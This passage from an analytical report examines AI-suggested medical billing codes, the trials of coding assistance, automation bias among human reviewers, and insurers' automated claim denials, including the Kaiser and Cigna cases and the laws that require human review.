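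Correcting only the errors found in an audit sample is therefore risky. Suppose an organization has submitted 10,000 software-suggested diagnoses, checks a random 200 and finds that 40 (20%) are wrong. If it deletes only those 40, about 1,960 wrong diagnoses probably remain. At $2,800 each, a typical amount in the Kaiser examples, they would total about $5.5 million. The government accused Kaiser of deleting only the diagnoses that its compliance audits had rejected while continuing to submit thousands of similar ones.

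Deleted codes can also be submitted again. Taylor alleged that in Colorado and Hawaii, Kaiser's system didn't mark a diagnosis as invalid after an audit, so it stayed in the patient's record, and that when Kaiser later searched the records for missed diagnoses, the system picked up the deleted diagnosis and Kaiser resubmitted it. Any tool that repeatedly scans old records could do the same unless it keeps a list of the codes that reviewers have rejected.

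An organization that finds such errors can report itself, as The Villages did in 2024. The government credited The Villages for disclosing the invalid codes, fixing the problem promptly and cooperating with the investigation, but the organization still paid $541.5 million. Three insurers that had benefited from its codes agreed to return related overpayments.

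## What trials found when coders worked with suggestions

The Kaiser filings can't show how the same people would have coded without the software, but a few trials have compared coding with and without suggestions. Coders were faster with suggestions in most of these trials, and average accuracy held steady or rose in the trials that measured it. None of the trials reports how often coders approved a wrong suggestion.

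### Five small trials

In a trial by Chomutare and colleagues, 15 nurses, doctors and professional coders in Norway and Sweden each coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department in one online sitting. The tool, Easy-ICD, listed five to seven codes for each note, and the participant picked one or more. Nine participants coded ten long notes unaided and then ten short notes with the tool. The other six used the tool on the long notes and coded the short ones unaided. A senior Swedish coder set the correct codes.

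Dai and colleagues ran their trial during routine work at the hospital in Kaohsiung, over 13 weeks in late 2024. Ten certified coders rotated weekly between coding manually and coding with one of three models. The coders knew whether they had AI help but not which model they were using. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, withdrew because they were unwilling to use the AI interface. A national change to a new version of ICD-10-CM ended the rotation early.

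*MKE-Coder*, a study in China by You, Liu and colleagues (2025), tested two novice coders and two with two to five years of experience. All four coded the same 100 records three times, once with the researchers' tool, once with a competing model called MSMN, and once unaided. They waited three weeks between rounds. Two coders with more than five years of experience set the correct codes.

An older Taiwanese study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (2021), used 60 discharge notes from a hospital in New Taipei City. Eight coders worked in four groups. Each group coded ten notes unaided, then five different notes with the model's predictions. The most experienced coder in the study set the correct codes.

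The oldest trial, by the AHIMA Foundation and the Cleveland Clinic, dates from 2013 and used the previous code system, ICD-9. Six coders worked with software and six without it on the same 25 inpatient cases, and all 12 coded the cases again six months later (Healthcare Innovation, *AHIMA Study*, 2013). The patients were complicated, with an average stay of 16 days (ACDIS, *AHIMA study finds CAC successes*). The clinic's own coding managers decided which codes were correct. 3M, which sells coding software and supplied the clinic, funded the study. It had earlier announced that its software would help the clinic save nearly $2 million in outsourcing, overtime and lost productivity (3M, 2010).

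| Trial | Coders | Coding time, without and with suggestions | Accuracy, without and with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomutare and colleagues, long notes | 15 | Median 270 and 121.5 seconds | 62% and 67% (not significant) |
| Chomutare and colleagues, short notes | The same 15 | Median 101.5 and 119 seconds (not significant) | 60% and 70% (not significant) |
| Dai and colleagues | 10 | Shorter with all three models | No comparison in the main text |
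| You and colleagues, novices | 2 | 34% faster | 8.65% higher |
| You and colleagues, intermediate coders | 2 | 37% faster | 3.35% higher |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | Median 5:39 and 5:43 minutes (not significant) | Median F1 of 0.832 and 0.922 |
| Cleveland Clinic, 2013 | 12 | 22% less time | No loss of precision or recall |

### Where the time savings came from

In the Scandinavian trial, the median time to code a long note was 55% lower with the tool. (The paper's figure of 46% is based on a different statistic, a median difference of 123 seconds.) But different people coded the long notes with and without the tool. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine unaided coders were Norwegian, while five of the six who used the tool were Swedish. In the trial's published plan, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), the researchers expected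 most participants to understand both languages, but reading medical notes in a second language probably still takes longer.

The short notes offer a rough check. There the mostly Norwegian group had the tool, and it was still slower than the mostly Swedish group without it. Let *g* be the Norwegian-majority group's time relative to the other group's, and let *t* be the time with the tool relative to the time without it. If the tool has the same proportional effect on long and short notes, then:

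- Long notes: *g* ÷ *t* = 270 ÷ 121.5 = 2.22
- Short notes: *g* × *t* = 119 ÷ 101.5 = 1.17

Multiplying the two lines gives *g*² = 2.61, so *g* is about 1.61. Dividing the second by the first gives *t*² = 0.53, so *t* is about 0.73. A tool that saves 27% of the time and a group that is 61% slower would therefore produce these medians. Chomutare and colleagues conclude instead that the tool helps more with longer notes, which is also plausible, and their design can't separate the two explanations.

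The long notes in the Scandinavian trial averaged only 307 words. The average discharge summary in MIMIC, the Boston collection, has about 1,600, according to You and colleagues. An American hospital could see a larger saving than the trial found, or a smaller one if coders have to search much more text to check each suggestion.

The Taiwanese hospital trial has far more records (10,688) but a different weakness, which is that manual coding was concentrated at the start. Coders used AI for 37% of records in October, 80% in November and 91% in December, whereas an equal rotation among the four ways of working would have kept the share near 75% every month. Anything else that made coding faster by December would therefore look like an effect of the AI.

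Suppose, with invented numbers, that coders handled 1,000 records in October and 1,000 in December. Each record took 20 minutes in October and 16 in December, with or without suggestions. The AI-assisted records would average 17.2 minutes and the manual ones 19.5, because a larger share of the AI-assisted records came from December. The tool would appear to save more than two minutes per record even though it had no effect. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes in workload or staffing could have affected the times, and their main analysis doesn't adjust for the week. Getting used to the screen is a less likely cause, since they say coders had been able to use it for manual entry since February 2023.

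Coders saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, although BioMistral's suggestions matched the final codes much better. They were faster even with the third model, HAN, which had an F1 of only 0.22 on the trial's records. If correct suggestions were the main reason for the saving, BioMistral should have saved more time than PubMedGPT-2. A list that leaves out half the codes may be quicker to check. If so, a hospital that picks a product by coding time could end up with more under-coding.

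The Chinese tool saves time partly by letting coders read less. It shows passages from the record next to each suggested code, and coders rated how well those passages supported the code. You et al. define full support as enough evidence for a coder to trust the code and "skip reviewing the entire medical record". Nearly half of the sets of passages got that rating. But a passage can support a code that the rest of the chart contradicts. For example, the tool could show a diagnosis of hyponatremia from one note when a later note attributes the low sodium result to a contaminated blood sample. A coder who read only the selected passage would approve the wrong code.

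Chen and colleagues found that the suggestions saved no time. They suggest that their coders were new to the system or that the cases were unusually simple, since the coders said a case normally took them 20 to 40 minutes and these took under six. Both explanations are reasonable, but if the cases were unusually simple, the accuracy results may not apply to typical ones.

### How much accuracy improved

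Neither accuracy gain in the Scandinavian trial was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points worse with the tool to 20 points better on long notes, and from 5 points worse to 26 points better on short notes. With 60 coded notes on one side of each comparison and 90 on the other, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 22 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the tool had no effect on accuracy.

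Across both note lengths, participants coded 103 of 150 notes correctly with the tool (69%) and 92 of 150 without it (61%). This suggests a real but modest improvement. The published intervals understate the uncertainty because the analysis treats every coded note as independent, even though each person coded 20 notes and people differ in skill.

Chen and colleagues found a significant improvement in F1, the score that combines precision and recall. Six of the eight coders improved, and the one with the lowest score rose from 0.652 to 0.892. The other two got worse. The most accurate coder in the group fell from 0.980 to 0.951 and took more than a minute longer per note, and the other fell from 0.848 to 0.827.

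Two small declines are weak evidence of harm, because with five notes in the second part, a coder's average falls by 0.03 if the score on one note drops from 1.0 to 0.85. Chance can also explain some of the gains, because a person who scores badly on one set of notes will usually do better on the next. The notes with suggestions also differed from the unaided ones and always came second, so easier notes or practice could have raised the scores.

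The Chinese trial avoids the problem of different notes because all four coders saw the same 100 records in every round. Novices gained more than intermediate coders, which fits the Taiwanese pattern of larger gains for weaker coders. The choice of tool also mattered. Judging by the differences You and colleagues report, MSMN improved the novices' accuracy by only about 2% and the intermediate coders' accuracy hardly at all. But there were only two coders at each level and no significance tests, so one unusual coder could account for much of any of these results. The paper doesn't report whether the order of the rounds varied. It lists the unaided round last, and if coders worked in that order, anything they remembered from earlier rounds would have helped them most in that one.

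In their abstract, Dai and colleagues say that AI assistance reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy", but their main text compares the groups on time and satisfaction, not accuracy. The precision and recall figures they give are for the software, so they don't show whether the coders became more or less accurate. To find out, someone would have to recode a random sample of assisted and manual records without knowing which were which.

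At the Cleveland Clinic, coders with the software were as accurate as coders without it, and more accurate than the software alone. Healthcare Innovation reports that adding a coder to the software improved precision for diagnoses and recall for procedures. The better precision probably means coders rejected some wrong diagnosis codes, which makes it the most direct evidence in these trials that human review reduces over-coding. However, these were skilled reviewers, whom the clinic required to reach 95% accuracy before they could work on inpatient records. *CAC's Effect on Accuracy Rates* (Roop, 2014) reports that the software's own recall also rose during the six months, but doesn't mention a rise in its precision.

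### What coders did with wrong suggestions

Participants in Scandinavia coded 47 of the 150 notes wrongly while using the tool, or about three in ten. These errors could have arisen in several ways:

- The correct code was on the list, and the participant chose another one.
- The correct code wasn't on the list, and the participant accepted a wrong suggestion.
- The participant ignored the list and looked up a wrong code.

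Participants showed automation bias only if they followed a wrong suggestion against the evidence in the note. Ignoring a correct suggestion was the opposite mistake, and if most errors were of that kind, warning coders to distrust the tool would make them less accurate.

Easy-ICD logged every suggestion and whether the participant accepted, changed or ignored it, so the researchers had the data to tell these errors apart. In their 2024 plan, Chomutare and colleagues said they would examine how wrong suggestions affected coders and how often coders adopted them, but the 2025 paper doesn't include this analysis. The trial also had 15 participants instead of the planned maximum of 30, and one senior coder set the correct codes instead of two working independently. Recruitment was difficult and the money ran out. The researchers published their raw data, so someone else may be able to do the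 missing analysis.

Coders at the Kaohsiung hospital apparently didn't approve everything the software suggested. Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, examined 2,632 stays from early 2023 in which a coder had checked the software's codes. The software's codes all matched the coder's in only 437 stays (17%). In the other 83%, the coder replaced, removed or added at least one code. These figures don't show how many wrong codes the coders missed.

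Lu and colleagues also handled disagreements in a way that favored the software. If the coder and the software had chosen different main diagnoses, a coding professional reread the record and could decide that the software's choice was acceptable too, which could raise the measured agreement. Nobody reread the records on which the coder and the software agreed, so the review could not detect a wrong code that the coder had approved.

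Lu and colleagues write that the AI system began operating at the hospital in February 2023, but Dai and colleagues, reporting on the later trial there, describe the interface as manual until October 2024. If coders had already worked with suggestions for many months, their "manual" coding in the trial may have reflected habits they picked up from the software.

Coders' opinions hint at who might struggle to reject a suggestion. In the Kaohsiung trial, coders with less than ten years of experience were less satisfied with the AI than senior coders. Dai and colleagues suggest that experienced coders may use the suggestions to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge them. The trial had only ten coders, so this is a guess, but if it is right, it would be a problem for any hospital that hoped to use the software to replace experience. In China, coders told You and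 colleagues that they trusted the tool more when they saw the supporting passages, and that they tolerated its mistakes more because they could see how those had happened. Showing the passages may make a tool more popular without making coders better at catching errors.

Unlike experiments on automation bias, these trials didn't deliberately include wrong suggestions. The software made errors of its own, but the published results don't separate them from its other suggestions.

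### What average accuracy can hide

If suggestions had made coders much worse on ordinary notes, average accuracy would probably have been lower in the 2013 Cleveland and 2021 Taiwanese studies. But average accuracy can rise even if coders stop checking the suggestions.

Suppose a coder working alone is right in a share *c* of decisions, and the software is right in a share *s*. With the software, the coder copies the suggestion without checking in a share *f* of decisions and works as before in the rest. Accuracy is then *fs* + (1 − *f*)*c*. Subtracting *c*, the accuracy without the software, gives a change of

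***f*(*s* − *c*)**

Copying therefore raises accuracy whenever the software is better than the coder. If the coder is right 60% of the time, the software is right 80% of the time, and the coder copies half of the suggestions, accuracy rises by 10 points, to 70%. Yet the coder catches none of the errors in the copied half. For a coder who is right 98% of the time, the same copying lowers accuracy by 9 points. (The formula assumes that coders copy equally often in easy and hard cases.)

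In the Chinese and older Taiwanese trials, weaker coders gained the most from suggestions and the best coder got slightly worse. Copying the suggestions would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that anyone copied, because careful use of good suggestions would also help weaker coders most. A hospital can't tell from the average result whether its coders are reviewing the software's suggestions or copying them.

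Average accuracy also combines extra codes and missing ones into a single score. Suppose a stay has ten correct codes. Working alone, a coder finds seven and adds no wrong ones, so precision is 100%, recall is 70% and F1 is 0.82. With suggestions, the coder finds all ten but also approves two wrong codes. Precision falls to 83%, recall rises to 100% and F1 rises to 0.91. These F1 scores are close to the medians that Chen and colleagues found, 0.832 and 0.922. Their published scores are consistent with coders adding either more or fewer wrong codes with the tool.

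In the example, the hospital has corrected three cases of under-coding and introduced two of over-coding. Most people would say the record has improved overall, but the insurer may disagree if one of the two wrong codes raises the payment. None of the trials has separate error figures for codes that raise the payment.

Some of the trials couldn't have tested this kind of over-coding. Easy-ICD suggests only codes for digestive diseases, and the Scandinavian participants had no claims to submit or revenue targets to meet. The Chinese tool finds a code for each diagnosis the doctor has listed. It can choose the wrong code, or code an old condition that no longer matters, but it isn't designed to infer a new diagnosis from a laboratory result.

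The trials are also too small to measure rare errors reliably. If 2% of stays had an unsupported suggestion that raised the payment, 150 assisted notes would contain about three such suggestions. Approving all three instead of rejecting them would change average accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

A hospital's own results can be just as hard to interpret. Children's Medical Center Dallas installed 3M's coding software in 2012. It aimed to raise productivity by 30% and its case mix index (the average payment weight of its stays) by 5%. Roop reports that coders recorded one more diagnosis per inpatient stay within the first month and three more by the end of the first year. Productivity rose by the planned 30%, and the index rose by 7.5%, then by 16% the following year.

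The hospital says the higher index describes its patients more accurately. That may be true, since a children's hospital with transplant and cancer services treats many very sick patients. Texas was also changing how it paid such hospitals, which gave coders a reason to be more thorough with or without new software. But Roop describes no comparison group and no audit of the added diagnoses, so they could be corrections, errors or a mixture.

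## Whether reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Software can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss something because the software didn't suggest it (an error of omission). Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, counts both as automation bias.

Suppose the software reads the pneumonia patient's chart and suggests hyponatremia (E87.1) from one low sodium result that no clinician mentioned. It misses her chronic kidney disease, although the doctor documented it and lowered her antibiotic dose because of it. A coder who approves the first code and doesn't look for the second has both over-coded and under-coded the chart. The software's log will record the approval but not the missed kidney disease, because nobody proposed a code for it.

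The catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers reject, measures how well they avoid errors of commission. Hospitals more often have the acceptance rate, the share of all suggestions that reviewers approve, but it is a poor substitute. If 950 of 1,000 suggestions are correct, a coder who judges every one correctly has an acceptance rate of 95% and a coder who approves everything has one of 100%, although their catch rates are 100% and zero.

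Even a low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias, because the coder might have made the same mistakes alone. In a made-up example, coders approve 80 of 200 wrong suggestions, a catch rate of 60%. Similar coders who see the same charts without suggestions add 30 of those 200 codes themselves. The suggestions then account for only 50 of the 80 wrong approvals. Measuring omissions also requires comparing how often coders with and without the software's list find the codes it missed.

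### Evidence from coders

No published study appears to have measured either error among medical coders or billing staff. The trials of coders, such as the one by Chomutare and colleagues, reported average accuracy, which does not separate these errors from ordinary mistakes.

The nearest evidence from people who assign ICD codes dates from 1980 and involves no suggestion software. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) describes how the National Center for Health Statistics checked cause-of-death codes. About 26 coders processed nearly two million death certificates a year. At first, a second person verified the codes while able to see the first coder's work. Starting with the 1970 data, the center instead had two more coders independently code a 10% sample without seeing the original codes, and it used the code that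 at least two of the three had chosen.

The center made the change because studies of other kinds of data had found that a verifier who sees the original code "tends to be biased toward" it. A coder who reviews software suggestions is in much the same position, with the software as the first coder. The comparison isn't exact, since people may trust a program more or less than a colleague, but it suggests that a reviewer can lean toward a code just because it is already there.

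Checking also left many errors in the Swedish census. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that experts recoded a sample from the 1970 census after the agency's verification and found 13.5% of the occupation codes wrong. This figure doesn't measure how often checkers caught errors, because the agency sometimes verified only a sample of the forms and many of the wrong codes may never have been checked.

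In 2021 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics planned an experiment much closer to the question. Its coders read short descriptions of workplace injuries and choose from thousands of codes, with accuracy ranging from 54% to 82%. The bureau already had software at least as accurate as trained coders and wanted to know how seeing its suggestions would affect them. Kaplan (2021) proposed asking participants to choose the worker's job title for each of 24 fictional injury reports. Only some participants would see suggestions. In half of the cases, the software's ratings would conflict with common sense, for example by giving "firefighter" a low probability for someone who spends the day putting out fires.

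Kaplan offered no specific predictions, partly because "very little research has been done on this topic". The plan also shows why such research is rare. The bureau had few coders to spare and worried that a bad experience in the experiment would make them reluctant to use the real tool later, so it planned to recruit online workers for a simplified task. A hospital with a dozen coders would face the same difficulty.

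*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) gives some reason for optimism. In the study, people without special training labeled social media posts with help from a model. They changed 101 of the model's labels from supportive to neutral or unrelated, and 88 from mere comment to supportive or opposed. The researchers conclude that these annotators were less susceptible to the model's errors than one might fear, but the counts don't show how many wrong labels the annotators left in place.

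### Errors that only a rule reveals

The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had people check greenhouse gas figures. The researchers recruited 2,784 participants online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the participant had to mark it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

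How often participants caught an error depended heavily on what kind of error it was:

- They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled the number.
- They caught about 77% of errors in which the number was in the table but belonged to another year or category.
- They caught 31% of errors in which the number broke the definitions they had to apply, even though those definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

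An unsupported hyponatremia code belongs with the last group. The chart does show a low sodium of 129, so the coder can find the mistake only by remembering that a provider has to indicate that the result matters. An invalid code is more like the garbled number, and billing software already catches invalid codes.

However, most participants also rejected a correct suggestion. To see that the AI's figure for one table was right, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% marked it correct. People who don't understand a rule can accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones. Because the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, it can't show how many of the missed errors came from trusting the AI and how many from not knowing the rule.

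Trained coders should do better than the participants, who had read three screens of instructions. Clinicians who answer a prompt about a diagnosis may perform more like the participants, because most clinicians have never studied the coding rules.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it favorably accepted more wrong suggestions than the skeptics, who were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no real difference to how they judged later ones. Perhaps three examples are too few to change someone's existing view of AI. A coder who has used the same software for a year has seen thousands of suggestions, so the result may not apply to them.

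### Radiologists, pathologists and physicians

Experiments with medical professionals show that expertise reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, using suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that very experienced radiologists in the study chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

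These figures compare accuracy after correct suggestions with accuracy after wrong ones, so the gap includes the benefit of the correct suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. If the very experienced radiologists would have been right 70% of the time on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 24.5 points and correct ones raised it by 12.3, which together make up the published drop of 36.8 points. The harm from wrong suggestions is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures imply, although it would still be large.

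Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 94 radiographers and students look at X-rays of arms and hands, decide whether they showed an abnormality, and then see the AI's feedback. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the patient had an abnormality. Participants trusted the AI less by the end.

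*Source-Dependent Deference* cites radiology research in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found when reading the same images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. If a coding tool leaves out a quarter of the correct codes, reviewers who fail to add them could matter as much as reviewers who approve wrong ones, though the hospital would lose money instead of the insurer.

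The pathology figure of 7% looks much more reassuring. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in an image. Each person judged 20 images without AI, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum for a certain genetic test.

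The second round produced 560 judgments. In 38 of them (7%), the person had answered correctly alone but then followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, following the AI corrected the person's wrong answer. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates moved closer to the true percentages on average.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analyzed the same experiment further, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the person's own first estimate. They describe influence of this kind with a measure called the weight of advice:

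**(final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)**

Suppose the true figure is 20%, the pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often reasonable, but here it takes the answer past the 25% line and makes it wrong. A coder has to either approve a code or reject it, and one who thinks a diagnosis is probably unsupported may need only a small push from the software to approve it.

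Sánchez reports that in a recent randomized trial, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. Van Zyl describes this effect as significant automation bias. To measure how much harm wrong advice does, a trial needs a comparison group that gets no advice. If that group gets correct advice instead, as in the mammography study, the difference between the groups also includes the benefit of correct advice. Sánchez says the evidence that relying on AI harms performance comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large the harm is.

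Physicians can also ignore good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. By the earlier formula for copied suggestions, a two-point gain corresponds to copying 2 ÷ (92 − 74) of the model's answers, or about one in nine. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true share could be zero. GPT-4 is now an old model, and physicians may have become more willing to rely on newer ones.

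### Why the rates differ so much

| Reviewers | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 80% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 55% |
| Online participants (Beck and colleagues) | Approvals of figures that broke a rule | 69% |
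| Online participants (Beck and colleagues) | Approvals of garbled figures | 18% |
| Pathology staff (Rosbach and colleagues) | Changes from right to wrong, out of all judgments | 7% |

Much of the difference between the pathology figure and the others comes from the denominator. The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right and those where the person was already wrong. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% line in 140 of the 560 judgments, and the person had been right without the AI in 100 of those. (The 140 and the 100 are invented.) People would then have given up a correct answer in 38 of those 100 cases, so the same behavior could be reported as either 7% or 38%.

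The pathology measure also leaves out people who were wrong at first and became more confident because the AI agreed with them. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) discusses this as "false confirmation". In coding, it would happen when a coder already believes that a low sodium result is enough for E87.1 and the software suggests that code. The suggestion doesn't cause the error, but it makes the coder less likely to doubt the code and look up the rule.

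However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it can't separate these changes from automation bias. Coders are inconsistent too. Lyberg mentions cases in which the same person coded the same material twice and chose a different code more than 10% of the time. Anyone who tests coders before and after they see suggestions therefore needs a second group that does both rounds without suggestions.

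People also have good reason to listen to advice when a task leaves room for doubt, such as estimating a percentage of cells by eye or choosing a BI-RADS category. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research finding that automation bias increases when output is harder to verify. Experience appears to protect people partly because experts can check an answer more easily. In the 2026 pathology analysis, people with more experience and more confidence in their unaided answers relied less on the AI.

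Two other figures fall between these extremes. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis which found that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely. For example, clinicians who would otherwise have been wrong in 20 of 100 cases would be wrong in about 25.

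### What carries over to coding

None of these rates can simply be applied to coders. But the experiments do suggest which suggestions coders will find hardest to reject.

A coder can confirm a supported code by finding one good passage. To reject an unsupported one, the coder has to establish that no clinician addressed the condition, which may mean reading the whole record, whereas a radiologist has the whole image in view. So a suggestion that rests on a laboratory value or an old problem list should be harder to reject than one that misreads a sentence the coder can see. Coders have an advantage over pathologists because the coding rules often give a definite answer once the coder has found the relevant text.

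The more suggestions coders have to review, the less time they have to read the chart for each one. In an invented example, a coder who handles 20 stays in an eight-hour day, with 15 software suggestions for each stay, has 96 seconds per suggestion, and that includes the time spent reading charts and looking for missing codes. The online participants in the emissions experiment took an average of 48 seconds on each of their last seven tables, and each table fit on one screen.

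Coders also rarely find out that they were wrong. A radiologist may eventually see a biopsy result, but a coder who approves an unsupported diagnosis usually sees the insurer pay the claim, which looks like confirmation. The insurer may challenge the code months later, but a different department often handles the dispute. Coders hear about missed codes even less often, because an insurer has no reason to point out a diagnosis that would have raised the bill. As a result, coders are likely to overestimate the software's accuracy.

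Better software may make reviewers less careful. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about drug errors, points out that people are more prone to automation bias when the automation is highly accurate. It doesn't follow that a hospital should prefer a worse tool. Let *p* be the software's precision and *c* the reviewers' catch rate. The number of wrong codes that reach the claim, per 100 suggestions, is

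**100 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)**

At 80% precision, 20 of every 100 suggested codes are wrong, and six get through if reviewers catch 70% of them. If an upgrade raises precision to 90% but the catch rate falls to 20%, eight get through, so billing becomes less accurate. At 95% precision, at most five can get through, even if reviewers stop checking entirely. After a smaller improvement in precision, a hospital can't tell whether the upgrade has helped unless it measures the catch rate again.

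The prescribing study describes people who looked at the information showing that the software was wrong and followed the software anyway, which the study calls "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that a coder opened the progress notes is therefore weak evidence that the coder checked the suggestion against them. The same study reports that attempts to reduce automation bias, including training people about it and letting them see the software fail, have had little success so far.

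Some of the tendency to accept wrong suggestions has little to do with computers. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Replacing the software with a junior coder who drafts the codes might therefore leave much of the problem in place, as the death certificate coders' experience also suggests.

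The earlier calculation of when software should suggest a code used catch rates of 90% and 50%. For obvious mistakes, 90% may be realistic. For codes that are wrong only because of a coding rule, 90% looks optimistic, since even very experienced radiologists got the right answer less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A hospital without its own measurements should probably plan for a rate closer to 50%.

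### Doctors who sign an insurer's denials

Insurers also have people approve claim denials generated by software. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software compared each procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When nothing matched, a Cigna doctor could sign the denial in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

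Cigna disputed the report and described PxDx as a simple tool that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and procedures. It also said the check takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. The second point is true, but a patient can still have to pay the bill.

A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files is not showing automation bias, because the process gave the doctor no other evidence to weigh against the software's answer. The average of 1.2 seconds reflects how Cigna set up the work more than how its doctors think. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules. Someone would have to read a random sample of the files to find out how many were wrong.

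Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that signing a batch of automated denials doesn't count as deciding. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to continue.

Some laws now require a person to make or review decisions about medical necessity. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting software alone deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional has to decide, considering the patient's medical history and the treating provider's recommendation. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another appropriate professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues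 it.

The California law is the more useful model because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. A rule that requires only a clinician's signature would allow a process like the one ProPublica described. But neither law sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to measure how often its reviewers disagree with the software, so an insurer could comply on paper while its reviewers approved nearly everything the software recommended.

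Laws about medical necessity may also not cover downcoding, in which the insurer accepts that the patient needed care but disputes the code and pays less. According to the American Hospital Association, some insurers make these cuts automatically, without reading the record. The hospital then has to appeal to be paid in full.

The association says that insurers often reverse the cuts on appeal, and presents this as proof of waste. It gives no reversal rate, and hospitals presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so reversals don't show how many of the cuts were wrong. The complaint still identifies a real weakness, because nobody approves an automated cut, and an insurer that hasn't read the record can't know whether it supports the hospital's code. The insurer's rule would reduce the payment whether the hospital had over-coded or coded correctly.

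Insurers and hospitals are also responding to each other. If an insurer's software rejects any claim that lacks a matching diagnosis, hospitals have another reason to buy software that finds diagnoses. Some of the added codes will be for diagnoses that the clinician documented and the coder forgot, but others will be there mainly because the insurer's rule requires them.

### Telling automation bias from other causes

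A coder may approve an unsupported E87.1 because they trust the software, but also because they have no time to read the chart, no practical way to reject the suggestion, a manager who wants more revenue, or no knowledge of the rule. The log looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Warning coders not to trust the software, for example, won't help someone who has 30 seconds per chart.

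**Lack of time** is the easiest to recognize when it is extreme. Nobody can read a hospital record in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short can't have included checking the evidence. Moderate times are much less informative, and they don't prove that the reviewer checked the evidence. In the emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

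Time pressure can make automation bias worse. In the pathology experiment, half of the judgments had a ten-second countdown. People gave up the same number of correct answers with and without it, 19 of 280 in each case. But they relied on the AI more under the countdown, and the wrong answers they adopted were further from the truth. With only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in frequency. A countdown on one image also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of working through a queue of 20 charts.

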